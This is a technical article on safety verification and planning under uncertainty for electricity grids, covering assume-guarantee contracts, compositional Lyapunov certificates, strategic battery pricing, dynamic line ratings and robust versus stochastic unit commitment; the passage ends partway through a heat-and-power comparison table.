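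When each region's promise depends on the other's, reasoning forward in time can avoid circularity. If both regions start within their promised limits, and if staying within them until now ensures that each stays within them at the next step, then neither can be the first to break its promise. This argument can fail in continuous time, where there is no next step. Suppose x changes at the rate √|y| and y at the rate √|x|, both start at zero, and each is promised to stay there. Each stays at zero as long as the other does, so both promises seem to hold. But x = y = t²/4 also solves the equations, and in that solution both quantities leave zero at the same time. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns of circular reasoning in systems like this, whose equations lack a smoothness condition. For systems that mix continuous change with sudden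 jumps, *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that fulfilling a contract in the ordinary sense is enough when influence runs one way along a chain, but generally not when it runs in a loop. Loops need a stronger condition, under which each guarantee holds for longer than its assumption does.

The promises must also be achievable. Suppose each region corrects half of its own deviation, receives a quarter of the other's, and faces an outside disturbance of up to 1 megawatt:

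e₁' = 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ + w₁ and e₂' = 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₁ + w₂

If region 2 keeps to P, region 1 must withstand 1 + 0.25P megawatts at each step, so its error bound is (1 + 0.25P)/(1 − 0.5) = 2 + 0.5P. The promise is achievable if this bound is at most P, so P must be at least 4 megawatts. A promise of 3 megawatts fails because the deviation could reach 3.5.

For this pair of regions, a joint model gives the same bound of 4 megawatts. The results differ if one of the links is reversed, so that a surplus in region 1 raises the flow in region 2 but a surplus in region 2 lowers the flow in region 1. The contracts still require 4 megawatts because they record only the size of each influence. A joint model also includes the sign, so it accounts for the deviations partly cancelling and gives a bound of about 2.7 megawatts.

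When there are many subsystems, their guarantees must be consistent with one another. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* requires the disturbances each subsystem can receive to lie inside the set assumed for it. A separate computation for each subsystem finds how far its possible behaviour extends beyond its guarantee, and how changes to all the subsystems' guarantees would reduce that excess. The method adds up these proposed changes to get the next set of guarantees, and repeats until the total excess is zero. Because the excess is a convex function of the sizes of the guaranteed sets, the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The method has handled systems with tens of thousands of dimensions.

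The guarantees that subsystems give each other can also follow a plan instead of being fixed. In *A Consistency Constraint-Based Approach to Coupled State Constraints* (Wiltz, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2022), each subsystem announces a reference path and guarantees to stay within a stated distance of it. Its neighbours need to guard only against deviations within that distance, and the subsystems improve their paths as they go along.

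### Putting separate proofs together

Capucci and Myers worked on this problem with funding from ARIA, the agency behind the gatekeeper programme. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for combining proofs about parts into a proof about the whole. Each part has a state s, an input i and an output v(s), and moves to a new state u(s, i). Let φ describe the safe states, α the inputs that the part assumes, and γ the outputs that it guarantees. The part is certified if

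φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

The assumption appears only in the upper line. A part that is in a safe state now meets its guarantee now, whatever its neighbours are doing, and needs the assumption only to remain safe at the next step. In the two-region example, each region's deviation is currently within 4 megawatts, so the other region's assumption holds for the coming step and both deviations are still within 4 megawatts after it. Each step's guarantee therefore depends on the previous step's, which avoids circular reasoning.

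An engineer can certify a whole system from its certified parts by checking the connections between them. The parts' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee claimed for the whole. This avoids having to analyse all the equations at once. Under another rule, a certificate for a simplified model carries over to the detailed system if the model correctly reproduces that system's steps.

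The paper extends the combining rule to Lyapunov functions, which are a standard tool for proving stability. A Lyapunov function φ is zero when the system is at rest and positive elsewhere, rather like stored energy. An engineer who shows that it tends to fall has shown that the system tends towards rest, without having to solve its equations. With an outside input a, the condition is

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − (φ − λ(φ))

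Here α(a) is the push from the input, λ(φ) is what Capucci and Myers call the slack, and φ − λ(φ) is the natural decay that remains after subtracting the slack. When systems are joined, their slacks add up, and the total must leave some decay. If the connections use slacks of 0.6φ and 0.3φ, a decay of 0.1φ remains, and an input whose push never exceeds 1 can hold φ at 10 at most. A further slack of 0.2φ would leave no decay, and the proof would fail. If λ(φ) = kφ, the limit on φ is the largest push divided by 1 − k, which has the same form as the error bound for the power line.

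An engineer can use these results to determine when separate certificates fit together, but not to produce the certificates. The paper's worked example joins two systems in sequence, a case control theorists had already settled, and the paper leaves practical tools to future work. The approach is attractive for a gatekeeper because different teams could separately verify models of the grid, the market and the telecoms network, as long as each team's guarantees covered what the others assumed.

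### Neighbours that react

A market makes no promises, and it may respond to the controller. Economists call a participant a price-taker if its trades leave the price unchanged, and a price-maker if they move it. A large battery can be a price-maker, because charging adds demand and raises the price while discharging adds supply and lowers it. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) describes the effect with the formula

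price = λ − α(p − b)

where λ is the price if the battery does nothing, p the amount it discharges and b the amount it charges. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that λ will be £60 per megawatt-hour, α is 10 pence per megawatt, and the owner could earn £45 later from the same energy. A controller that treats the price as exogenous discharges the battery's full 200 megawatts. The price falls to £40, and the owner loses £5 on every megawatt-hour although the forecast was perfect. A controller that takes its own effect into account would discharge 75 megawatts and receive £52.50.

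In that example the mistake costs money, but a reacting neighbour can also undo a safety guarantee. Suppose the wind farms beside the power line are replaced with batteries run by traders, which still can't change the flow by more than 4 megawatts in five minutes. The 8-megawatt error bound still holds, since it allows for deliberate reactions. But suppose the forecast is accurate to 1 megawatt only while the controller is idle, because traders offset 30 per cent of any adjustment the controller makes. An adjustment of 10 megawatts then brings an unpredicted 3 megawatts in the opposite direction. The residual can reach 4 megawatts and the error bound is 8 again, so the forecast no longer frees any capacity on the line.

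The engineer has to model the traders' reaction to recover the 6 megawatts. If traders always offset exactly 30 per cent of an adjustment, the controller can make each adjustment larger to compensate, and the error bound returns to 2 megawatts. Cancelling a 4-megawatt change then uses 4/0.7, or about 5.7 megawatts, of the power station's range. If the engineer knows only that traders offset between 20 and 40 per cent, up to a tenth of a 10-megawatt adjustment remains unpredicted. The residual is then 2 megawatts and the error bound is 4 megawatts. This rough model recovers 4 of the 6 megawatts, but the guarantee then depends on the share that traders offset staying in that range after they have had time to learn how the controller behaves.

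Real reactions are harder to describe than a fixed percentage. *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (2026) notes that modellers often assume a straight-line response for convenience, but market evidence shows that prices climb much more steeply as supply nears its limit. A straight-line model fitted to ordinary days would therefore understate the reaction on days when the grid has the least spare capacity.

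A battery's response also depends on how full it is. *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Yinjun-Wang and Udell, 2026) models a battery too small to affect the price. When the battery holds little energy, greater uncertainty about future prices raises the price at which it offers to sell, but when it holds plenty, the same uncertainty can lower that price. A modeller therefore needs to know or estimate the charge in other people's batteries to predict how they will respond. Bids alone can mislead, because a battery that cannot affect the price may still hold back energy in a way that looks like manipulation.

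Whether a price is exogenous, meaning unaffected by the system being controlled, can depend on how many batteries one controller runs. In Britain's balancing market, where the grid operator buys last-minute changes in output, *Decarbonising price formation* (2026) finds that no single battery can set prices alone. The fleet as a whole, however, now routinely influences them, and by 2025 the battery actions that the operator accepted were about £9 to £10 per megawatt-hour more favourable than the next alternatives from other sources. An engineer could reasonably treat the price as exogenous for one battery, but would be wrong to do so for a controller that ran much of the fleet, or for many separate controllers that used the same model and so acted at the same moment.

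## How much capacity do worst-case weather assumptions leave unused?

Unlike a market, the weather does not react to the grid operator, so its effects are easier to isolate and measure. The best evidence comes from overhead power lines. Each line has a *rating*, the most current it may carry, which engineers traditionally calculate for hot, sunny and almost windless weather. Using a forecast of the air temperature instead typically raises the rating by 3 to 15 per cent, and measuring the wind as well typically raises it by 10 to 40 per cent. But the traditional rating is too high on some lines, and in some hours on many others.

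### Why the weather limits a power line

Current heats a power line, and the metal expands, so the line sags towards the trees and roads below. *Increasing Transmission Line Capacity Through Ratings* (2022), a white paper from the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes how heat also weakens the metal, which may then break in a later storm, and makes joints and fittings more likely to fail.

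Engineers therefore set a maximum temperature for the line, such as 75 or 100°C, and calculate the current that would just hold it there. At a steady temperature, the heat produced by the current equals the heat lost to the surroundings minus the heat gained from the sun:

I²R = q_c + q_r − q_s

Here I is the current, R the resistance of a metre of line, q_c the heat that the air carries away, q_r the heat that the line radiates and q_s the heat that it absorbs from the sun. The rating is therefore

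I = √((q_c + q_r − q_s) / R)

with every term calculated at the maximum temperature.

Both kinds of heat loss grow with the temperature gap between the line and the air. Suppose a line is allowed to reach 100°C, its heat loss is proportional to the gap, and everything else is fixed. The gap is 60 degrees when the air is at 40°C and 80 degrees when it is at 20°C, so the line can lose a third more heat on the cooler day. Because heating is proportional to the square of the current, the line can then carry about 15 per cent more current (√(80/60) ≈ 1.15). For a line limited to 75°C, the same change in air temperature allows about 25 per cent more.

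Wind can make a much larger difference. Brown, Obika and colleagues (2024), in *Hourly dynamic line ratings for existing transmission across the contiguous United States*, give the standard formulas, in which the heat carried away by a moderate wind grows with the wind speed to the power 0.6. If wind were the only source of cooling, doubling its speed would raise the rating by about 23 per cent. The real gain is smaller because the conductor also loses heat by radiation, which does not depend on wind. In Filleau's *Impacts of FERC Order 881 on Utilities*, a conductor used by Tacoma Power, a utility in Washington State, is rated at 1,450 amperes in a wind of 0.61 metres per second (2 feet per second) and 1,707 amperes at twice that speed, an increase of 18 per cent.

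By the same formulas, wind blowing along a line removes only about 39 per cent as much heat as wind of the same speed blowing across it. *Leveraging the Existing German Transmission Grid with Dynamic Line Rating* (2023) calculates that a typical German line can safely carry four to five times as much current in a strong, cold wind blowing across it as at 40°C with little wind.

### From assumed to measured weather

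The main types of rating differ in which weather variables they fix in advance. The fixed values below are the ones that Brown and colleagues use, though utilities vary in their choices:

| Type of rating | Air temperature | Sunshine | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 40°C all year | Full sun | 0.61 m/s |
| Seasonal | One value per season | Full sun | 0.61 m/s |
| Ambient-adjusted | Hourly forecast | Full sun by day, none at night | 0.61 m/s |
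| Dynamic | Measured or forecast | Measured or forecast | Measured or forecast |

A seasonal rating sets a separate temperature bound for each season. An ambient-adjusted rating, which the US energy regulator FERC now requires, replaces that bound with a forecast but keeps the assumption about wind. A dynamic rating replaces the wind assumption too. Modelling sunshine in more detail adds less capacity. On the median line in Brown and colleagues' study, calculating the sun's strength under a clear sky, rather than only distinguishing day from night, raised the rating by at least 7 per cent in a fifth of hours. Accounting for actual cloud added at least another 1 per cent in a fifth of hours.

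Operators need ratings for the coming hours, so they must forecast the weather as well as measure it, and they still need to bound the remaining forecast error. This is easier for temperature, which changes slowly over time and distance, than for wind, which can differ from one span of a line to the next. In 2022, EPRI considered wind too uncertain for forecasting dynamic ratings. EPRI's 2024 fact sheet, *Dynamic Line Ratings*, suggests reducing each rating in proportion to its uncertainty. This reduction serves the same purpose as the 2 megawatts of headroom left in the earlier power-line example after the controller received a forecast.

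### How much capacity operators gain

*Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings* (Tsuchida, 2026) estimates that ambient-adjusted ratings usually give 5 to 15 per cent more capacity than fixed ratings, and that dynamic ratings usually give 10 to 40 per cent more, or higher. Tsuchida, of the consultancy Brattle, wrote the paper for ACORE, a renewable-energy trade group, with information from three companies that sell dynamic rating systems.

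The paper's most detailed example covers July 2024 to July 2025 on a single line run by Great River Energy, a Minnesota power cooperative. Dynamic ratings averaged 50.5 per cent above the old seasonal rating in summer and 22.5 per cent above it in winter. Ambient-adjusted ratings averaged 20.1 per cent above it in summer but 8.8 per cent below it in winter.

Sources that don't sell the technology give similar figures for dynamic ratings and lower ones for ambient-adjusted ratings. EPRI's white paper puts typical gains in practice at 20 to 40 per cent for dynamic ratings and 3 to 7 per cent for ambient-adjusted ratings. These are lower than the theoretical gains because operators limit how often ratings change in the control room. For example, a utility might use one rating for all temperatures between 21 and 27°C.

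Brown and colleagues, at a US national laboratory, estimated the effect of wind separately, using seven years of past weather to calculate hourly ratings for about 52,000 American lines. They started from a rating based on the actual temperature and sunshine, then replaced the assumed wind with the actual wind. On the median line, this raised the rating by at least 8 per cent in half of all hours and by at least 26 per cent in a fifth. In another fifth of hours, it lowered the rating by at least 7 per cent. An operator would gain somewhat less, because the calculation leaves out forecast errors.

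The size of the gain also depends on the rating used for comparison. According to EPRI's fact sheet, published figures often use a static rating that the utility has already abandoned. Latitude Media's *Can AES rally utility support for dynamic line rating* reports that dynamic ratings on a line run by the power company AES averaged 61 per cent above the static rating, but only 32 per cent above ambient-adjusted ratings.

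Not all of the extra capacity is usable. Jones, Dvorkin and Craig note in *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (2026) that lines longer than about 100 kilometres usually reach a voltage or stability limit before they overheat. Transformers and protective equipment also have limits. Grid studies therefore often cap a line's rating at 1.3 to 1.5 times its fixed value, however strong the wind.

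### What the extra capacity is worth

Extra capacity has value mainly when a line is congested and cheap power cannot get through, so the operator has to run a more expensive plant on the other side. Tsuchida cites an estimate by the Texas utility Oncor that 5 per cent more capacity would relieve up to 60 per cent of congestion and that 10 per cent more would relieve most of it.

MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, had $597 million of real-time congestion in autumn 2025. *IMM Quarterly Report* (Milton, 2026), a presentation by MISO's independent market monitor, estimates that ambient-adjusted ratings, which vary with temperature, would have saved $72.4 million. Emergency ratings, which allow higher flows for short periods, would have saved another $23.4 million. MISO could already accept ambient-adjusted ratings, but fewer than a fifth of the constraints that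 restricted flows used them.

Some of these savings would not have required a forecast. One constraint in MISO's network caused $63 million in congestion costs between 1 October and 1 December, when its winter rating took effect. Milton concludes that switching to that rating earlier would have avoided almost all of these costs.

Dynamic ratings need sensors, but these can be cheap compared with building work. Lehmann, Rosenberger and Elko (2022), in *Dynamic Line Ratings Operations Integration*, describe the options the Pennsylvania utility PPL considered for two congested paths. Replacing the conductors would have cost $0.5 million a mile and taken two to three years, and a full rebuild $2–3 million a mile and three to five years. A dynamic rating system would cost less than $1 million and could be installed in about a year without switching off the lines.

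Tsuchida reports that the system saved $2 million in congestion costs on one path and nearly $60 million on the other. The larger figure is doubtful, because it is described as an annual saving in the paper's main text but as a winter saving in a footnote. It is also well above the $23.5 million a year in congestion costs that PPL had projected for both paths together in 2025. The investment still looks sound, because if the sensors removed only a tenth of the projected congestion, they would repay $1 million in about five months.

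The case for sensors is weaker across a whole network. Jones and colleagues modelled the grid of the western United States in the middle of the century. Compared with planning on static ratings, ambient-adjusted ratings reduced the new transmission capacity needed by 13 to 29 per cent, and dynamic ratings by 13 to 31 per cent. Measuring wind therefore added little to the benefit of measuring temperature. Sensors cost at least $45,000 to $50,000 a mile, which could make dynamic ratings at least as expensive as planning with static ratings.

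### When fixed ratings are too high

On Great River Energy's line, dynamic ratings fell below the seasonal rating 2 to 3 per cent of the time in summer. During those periods, the seasonal rating allowed more current than was safe in the actual weather. Temperatures in the winter of 2024–25 were generally higher than the one used to set the winter rating, and correcting for this lowered the limit by 8.8 per cent. On average, strong winds more than made up for the warmer air, but the operator could not tell from the seasonal rating when the winds would drop.

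EPRI's white paper also reports that, in field monitoring, some utilities' static ratings exceeded the true capacity of their lines more than 10 per cent of the time. Seasonal ratings were generally too cautious in summer but not cautious enough in winter. According to EPRI's later fact sheet, dynamic ratings in a significant number of field trials were below the traditional ones 20 to 40 per cent of the time, because parts of the lines were sheltered from the wind.

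This can happen because the traditional assumptions are milder than the worst possible weather. They include a light wind, usually blowing straight across the line, which is the direction that cools it most. In practice the line is protected mostly because heat, strong sun and still air seldom coincide. At one site that Brown and colleagues examined, only one hour in seven years was at least as hot, sunny and still as the static rating assumes, although the wind alone was that weak in 7.4 per cent of hours.

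An ambient-adjusted rating can remove this protection. Suppose again that a line may reach 100°C and that its static rating assumes air at 40°C and a wind of 0.61 metres per second. On a 10°C day, the gap between line and air can be 90 degrees instead of 60. At the static rating, the line therefore stays within its limit even if a lull in the wind cuts the heat it loses per degree of that gap by a third. An ambient-adjusted rating uses up this margin by allowing √(90/60) ≈ 1.22 times the current. At that current, the line overheats whenever the wind falls below 0.61 metres per second. According to EPRI's white paper, a line with an ambient-adjusted rating can easily run more than 30°C hotter than assumed on a cool, still day. Modelling one variable can make the line less safe if the bound on another was not cautious enough by itself.

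Idaho National Laboratory estimated that 11 lines, if loaded to their ambient-adjusted ratings, would exceed their thermal limits between 4.4 and 60.2 per cent of the time, most often in places with little wind. Real lines seldom carry their full rating, so actual overloads should be rarer. In Jones and colleagues' model, ambient-adjusted ratings were above the true capacity 37 to 45 per cent of the time, but the average line was overloaded only 1.4 per cent of the time. The worst-affected lines were overloaded up to 35 per cent of the time, and one overload lasted 96 hours. These figures depend on the model's cautious assumption that lines are cooled by only a third of the wind speed in the weather data.

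A utility can avoid this risk without measuring the wind by assuming that there is none. Brown and colleagues found that, on the median line, an ambient-adjusted rating with no wind was at least 9 per cent above the static rating in half of all hours, but at least 4 per cent below it in a fifth of them. Measuring the wind also adds more capacity under this stricter assumption. In half of all hours, using the actual wind raised the rating by at least 35 per cent, compared with at least 8 per cent when the assumed wind was 0.61 metres per second. Traditional ratings therefore leave so little capacity unused partly because they accept some risk of overheating.

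Fixed ratings can also become too high as the climate warms if utilities keep basing them on past temperatures. Jones and colleagues estimate that by the middle of the century, higher temperatures will reduce static ratings in the western United States by 2 per cent on average and by up to 5 per cent on some lines.

According to Filleau, Tacoma Power's table of line ratings stopped at an air temperature of 30°C, although Tacoma had reached 40.6°C in June 2021. When the utility calculated ratings for hotter days, many fell almost to zero above 38°C. These lines could not safely exceed 49°C, so at 38°C they could be only 11 degrees hotter than the air, and heat from the sun offset most of the cooling. In a simulation at 40.6°C, more than ten sections of line were overloaded, and some major lines carried four or five times their rating.

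Tacoma Power solved most of the problem without building new lines. It reviewed laser surveys of how far its lines hung above the ground and found that many could safely run hotter than their ratings assumed. It spent about $500,000 on repairs and adjustments that raised the limits of others. It also studied wind records since 1950 and assumed stronger winds on very hot days. With these changes, the simulated network stayed within its limits even at 46°C. Of its 328 line sections, 268 now had a higher rating at 46°C than the old table had given them at 30°C. The old ratings did not cover the hottest weather, and they also underestimated what most of the lines could carry.

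## Are bounds or models cheaper for markets and power scheduling?

A grid operator also has to decide which power stations will run tomorrow before knowing how much wind there will be. In simulations of whole grids, plans based on worst-case bounds usually cost within about 1 per cent of those based on a weather model. Both tend to do better than the older practice of holding a fixed amount of spare capacity, mainly because they avoid shortages. Prices need separate treatment because a wrong price forecast costs money but doesn't directly endanger the grid.

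Starting a large power station takes hours and costs money, so operators decide a day ahead which stations will be on in each hour. Engineers call this decision *unit commitment*. On the day, operators can change how much the running stations produce, but they often can't start another large one in time.

### Four ways to plan for an uncertain day

Suppose demand will be 1,000 megawatts for one hour tomorrow evening. Station A can supply 700 megawatts, and wind farms are forecast to supply 300. Station B could supply another 200, but having it ready costs £10,000, and the operator must decide today whether to do so. If the wind farms deliver only 200 megawatts and station B is off, customers go without 100 megawatt-hours. At £5,000 per megawatt-hour, that shortage costs £500,000.

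A fixed reserve rule requires a set amount of spare capacity, say 100 megawatts every evening, so Station B runs no matter how reliable the forecast is.

A robust plan has to withstand every outcome in its uncertainty set. Station B therefore runs if wind power could be anywhere from 200 to 400 megawatts, but stays off if the operator can rule out anything below 300.

A stochastic plan uses modelled scenarios with probabilities and minimises the average cost across them. If the 100-megawatt shortfall has a 5 per cent probability, leaving station B off costs £25,000 on average, so the operator runs it. At 1 per cent, the average cost is only £5,000, so the operator leaves the station off and accepts the risk.

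Let x stand for the on/off decisions, c(x) for their cost, and d(x, w) for the later cost of fuel and shortages if the wind turns out to be w. The robust plan minimises

c(x) + the largest d(x, w) for any w in the uncertainty set

and the stochastic plan minimises

c(x) + p₁d(x, w₁) + p₂d(x, w₂) + ... + pₙd(x, wₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n scenarios.

The fourth method is a robust plan whose uncertainty set follows a model of the weather. An ordinary, or *static*, set bounds each hour separately, so it includes days on which the wind jumps from one extreme to the other within an hour. Lorca and Sun (2016), in *Multistage Robust Unit Commitment with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets and Energy Storage*, link the hours together:

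uₜ = A·uₜ₋₁ + B·vₜ, with the size of vₜ at most Γ

Here uₜ is how far wind and solar power depart from their usual daily pattern in hour t. The matrix A describes how these departures persist from one hour to the next, and B describes how different farms vary together. vₜ is the residual, and Γ is its bound. Lorca and Sun call the result a *dynamic* set.

Suppose that a group of wind farms can be up to 100 megawatts above or below forecast. Under a static set, their output could fall by 200 megawatts in an hour, and the operator would need enough running stations to make up the difference within that hour. Now suppose that each hour's deviation is 0.8 times the previous one plus a surprise of at most 20 megawatts in either direction. The deviation can still reach 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100 megawatts, but it cannot change by more than 40 megawatts in an hour, so the operator needs far less fast-responding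 capacity.

### How much a weather model adds

Lorca and Sun tested three of these methods on an adapted model of the Polish grid, with 289 conventional generators, 60 wind farms, 30 solar farms and ten storage units. The wind and solar data came from the western United States. They simulated 100 days, on which renewable sources could supply about 35 per cent of demand on average. They set a penalty of $5,000 for every megawatt-hour by which supply missed demand or a line exceeded its limit.

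The fixed-reserve plan held a multiple of the standard deviation of net load, which is demand minus available wind and solar power. Lorca and Sun tried six multiples, as well as six sizes of each uncertainty set. They compared the cheapest fixed-reserve plan with the cheapest static plan and with the cheapest dynamic plan that broke no limits:

| Plan | Average cost per day | Cost without penalties | Hours with a violation | Available wind and solar power used |
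|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reserve | $12.520m | $11.365m | 9.6% | 99.0% |
| Robust, static set | $11.639m | $11.639m | 0% | 96.7% |
| Robust, dynamic set | $11.567m | $11.567m | 0% | 99.1% |

The static set cut the average cost by 7.04 per cent and the dynamic set by 7.62 per cent, so more than nine-tenths of the saving did not require the weather model. The model did let the operator use more of the available wind and solar power, leaving 0.9 per cent unused, compared with 3.3 per cent under the static plan.

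The column without penalties subtracts the published penalty costs, treated as hourly averages because only that reading fits the totals. Without penalties, the fixed-reserve plan was the cheapest, and the robust plans cost about 2 per cent more to run. The robust plans had lower total costs once penalties were included because they avoided about 230 megawatt-hours of violations a day. If the dispatch decisions stayed the same, the static plan would be worth its extra cost only if avoiding a megawatt-hour of violation were worth more than about $1,200, and the dynamic plan only if it were worth more than about $900.

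The comparison also favours the robust plans, because the best fixed reserve was the largest that Lorca and Sun tried. Raising the reserve from three to four standard deviations cut the average cost from $17.0 million to $12.5 million, so an even larger reserve might have narrowed the gap.

The 0.62 per cent difference between the two robust plans is also hard to attribute to the weather model. The dynamic plan used a different rule for adjusting output during the day, which made much better use of storage. Lorca and Sun also generated the test days from the same statistical model that they used to build the dynamic set, so the test could not show how real weather would depart from that model.

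Making the set too small cost far more than making it too large. At the smallest size, the static plan cost $24.8 million a day, more than any of the fixed-reserve plans, while the dynamic plan cost $12.1 million. Enlarging the set from the best size to the largest raised the static plan's cost by only 1 per cent. An operator who is unsure how far to trust a bound therefore has good reason to widen it.

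### What other comparisons found

*Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (De Mars, 2022) reviews the earlier research. The best-known robust study, by Bertsimas and colleagues in 2013, used a 312-generator model of the New England grid. Its robust plans cost 0.34 to 5.48 per cent less on average than plans with a fixed reserve. Costs also varied much more with the fixed reserve, with a standard deviation 8 to 14 times as high. According to ESIG, a non-profit association for grid engineers, New England's grid operator was applying the method through a scheme called Do Not Exceed.

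Robust plans cost more on uneventful days. In a study by Lee and colleagues that de Mars describes, the robust plan cost 0.8 per cent more than the ordinary one when demand was as expected. In the worst case, only the robust plan could supply all customers. Whether the extra cost is good value depends on how often bad days occur, which the robust method does not estimate.

Stochastic plans use such estimates, but their savings over fixed reserves have been modest. The studies that de Mars reviews report savings of 0.25 to 0.9 per cent on the Irish grid, 0.3 per cent on the British grid and 1.3 per cent on a standard 32-generator test system. In one Irish study, the fixed-reserve plan cost 1.75 per cent more than a plan made with perfect foresight, and the stochastic plan cost 1.5 per cent more. Stochastic planning therefore removed only about a seventh of the extra cost caused by uncertainty,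 and even a perfect model would have saved less than 2 per cent on that grid.

A direct comparison of robust and stochastic plans comes from Blanco and Morales (2016), in *An Efficient Robust Solution to the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem*. On a small test grid with five generators, one wind farm and ten wind scenarios, the results were:

| Plan | Expected cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
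| Stochastic | $286,602 | $311,534 |
| Robust | $287,131 | $307,030 |

The robust plan cost 0.18 per cent more than the stochastic plan on average and 1.4 per cent less in the worst case. The main difference was that the stochastic plan relied more on a small, flexible generator, which let the grid take advantage of strong wind.

Blanco and Morales also found a way to make a plan that falls between the robust and stochastic ones. They sort the scenarios into groups of similar days, take the worst day in each group and weight it by the group's probability. A single group gives the robust plan, and one group per scenario gives the stochastic plan. The planner can therefore use probabilities for broad types of day without trusting the probability of each scenario.

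The robust plan can be faster to compute than the stochastic one, but only with a suitable method. On a larger grid with 96 generators and 50 scenarios, Blanco and Morales's direct calculation took over 21 hours for the robust plan and about two and a half hours for the stochastic one. They then found that three scenarios were enough to determine the worst case. This cut the time for the robust plan to 144 seconds, while the stochastic plan still needed all 50 scenarios and more than two hours.

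De Mars also developed a planner that learns by trial and error in a simulator based on British data. On problems with up to 100 generators, it cut costs by up to 1.4 per cent compared with conventional plans. When generators could also fail, it cut costs by more than 2 per cent compared with a rule that covers the loss of a set number of generators. These savings are similar to those from stochastic planning.

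### Uncertainty sets built from past data

Recent research has made bounds harder to distinguish from models by building uncertainty sets directly from records. In *Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization*, Gamboa, Street and colleagues (2025) let the set depend on current conditions, such as a forecast. They combine past days in weighted averages and keep only the combinations whose average conditions match today's.

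Suppose an operator has records of four days. On two of them, the forecast was 200 megawatts of wind power, and the farms delivered 150 and 230. On the third, the forecast was 100 and the output was 80. On the fourth, the forecast was 300 and the output was 340. An uncertainty set that ignores the forecast runs from 80 to 340 megawatts. If today's forecast is 200, a set based only on the days with that forecast runs from 150 to 230, which is less than a third as wide.

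The method has a weakness on unusual days. If the forecast is 350 megawatts, no combination of past days matches it, and the set is empty. Gamboa and colleagues therefore accept combinations within a chosen distance of today's conditions. The smallest distance that works in this example is 50, but it admits only the fourth day, so the set contains the single value 340. The plan would then have almost no protection on the day the operator has the least experience with, so a cautious operator would have to choose a larger distance.

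Gamboa and colleagues tested the method on grids with up to about 10,000 nodes and report that it gave lower operating costs than robust plans that ignore current conditions. Narrowing an uncertainty set never raises the worst-case cost calculated from it, so a better test of the set is how often the real outcome falls outside it.

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) plans the operation of four generating units using weekday demand in mainland Spain from 2014 to 2024, and puts an upper limit on the probability that the plan will fail to meet demand on a new day. To calculate this limit, it removes past days one at a time to find which ones the plan depends on. If the plan depends on only a few days, it is less likely to fail on a new one.

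The length of the record limits how strong such a guarantee can be. Eleven years contain about 2,870 weekdays. If a plan chosen in advance survived all of them, and the days were independent and alike, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that its chance of failure was below about one in a thousand per day. Showing that the chance was below one in a million would take more than 11,000 years of data. A plan tested on the same days it was fitted to would need even more. A guarantee against rare failures therefore requires either a cautious bound or a model that people trust for reasons beyond its past record.

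*Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem* (2026) reports a much larger gain in scheduling generation for a day-ahead market with offshore wind. At every level of uncertainty except the lowest, a plan that ignored worst-case outcomes cost 37 to 76 per cent more than the robust plan. Its day-ahead cost was low, but it then needed two to five times as much spending on last-minute changes to generation. This is a less demanding comparison than Lorca and Sun's, in which the competing plan held up to four standard deviations of reserve. The results show how costly it is to ignore uncertainty, but they provide little evidence about whether to bound it or model it.

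### How much reserve to hold

Most operators still need a figure for how many megawatts of reserve to hold, but the Polish test shows why a total alone is not enough. If errors follow a normal distribution, a reserve of four standard deviations should fall short about once in 30,000 hours, yet the plan with that reserve broke a limit in almost one hour in ten. Its reserve rule added up spare megawatts without checking whether the stations could raise their output quickly enough, or whether the power lines could carry the extra power to where it was needed. The robust plans included both checks for every outcome in their uncertainty sets.

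An operator can also hold less reserve on average by setting the amount daily, as Elia does in Belgium. Suppose a grid needs 1,000 megawatts of reserve on windy days, which make up a quarter of the year, and 600 on the others. A fixed requirement would have to be 1,000 megawatts all year, while a daily one would average 700. This 30 per cent saving depends on recognising windy days in advance. If the operator mistakes a windy day for a calm one, the reserve is 400 megawatts too small. A minimum reserve limits the shortfall from such mistakes.

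In its Frequency Risk and Control Reports, introduced after the 2019 power cut, Great Britain's grid operator weighs the cost of covering different losses of generation against how likely they are and how far they would move the frequency. As in a stochastic plan, the operator can then decide that some rare combinations of losses are too expensive to cover.

### What a bound on prices protects

An unexpected fall in the wind can leave a grid short of power, whereas an unexpected price mainly changes who gains or loses money. Suppose a battery owner can buy 100 megawatt-hours at £40 each and expects to sell them in the evening at £60, though the price could be anywhere from £30 to £90. If we ignore energy lost in the battery, an owner who plans for the worst case does not trade, because selling at £30 would lose £1,000. This caution gives up an expected profit of £2,000 without making the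 grid safer, so it makes sense only if the owner could not afford the loss.

*Commitment and Dispatch of Heat and Power Units* (Zugno, Morales and Madsen, 2015) treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently for this reason. It considers a company in Copenhagen that sells electricity on the market and must also heat part of the city. The robust plan has to meet every heat demand within a bound. For electricity prices, it uses only the average and how prices vary with heat demand.

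A bound on prices as strict as one on heat demand would be of little use. Zugno and colleagues assumed a typical forecast error of about 7 per cent for heat demand and 33 per cent for prices in the balancing market, where companies settle differences from their schedules. A bound of three standard deviations would allow heat demand to vary by about a fifth either way, but would allow prices to range from almost nothing to twice the expected value.

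They compared the robust plan with one that used only expected values and with a stochastic plan based on 100 scenarios. On the winter day with the highest heat demand, the results were:

| Plan | Average profit | Largest heat shortfall | Average heat shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected values only | €455,816 | 746 MWh | 69.5 MWh |
| Stochastic | €448,946 | 160 MWh | 2.1 MWh |
| Robust, bound of 2.4 standard deviations | €443,474 | 127 MWh | 0.5 MWh |
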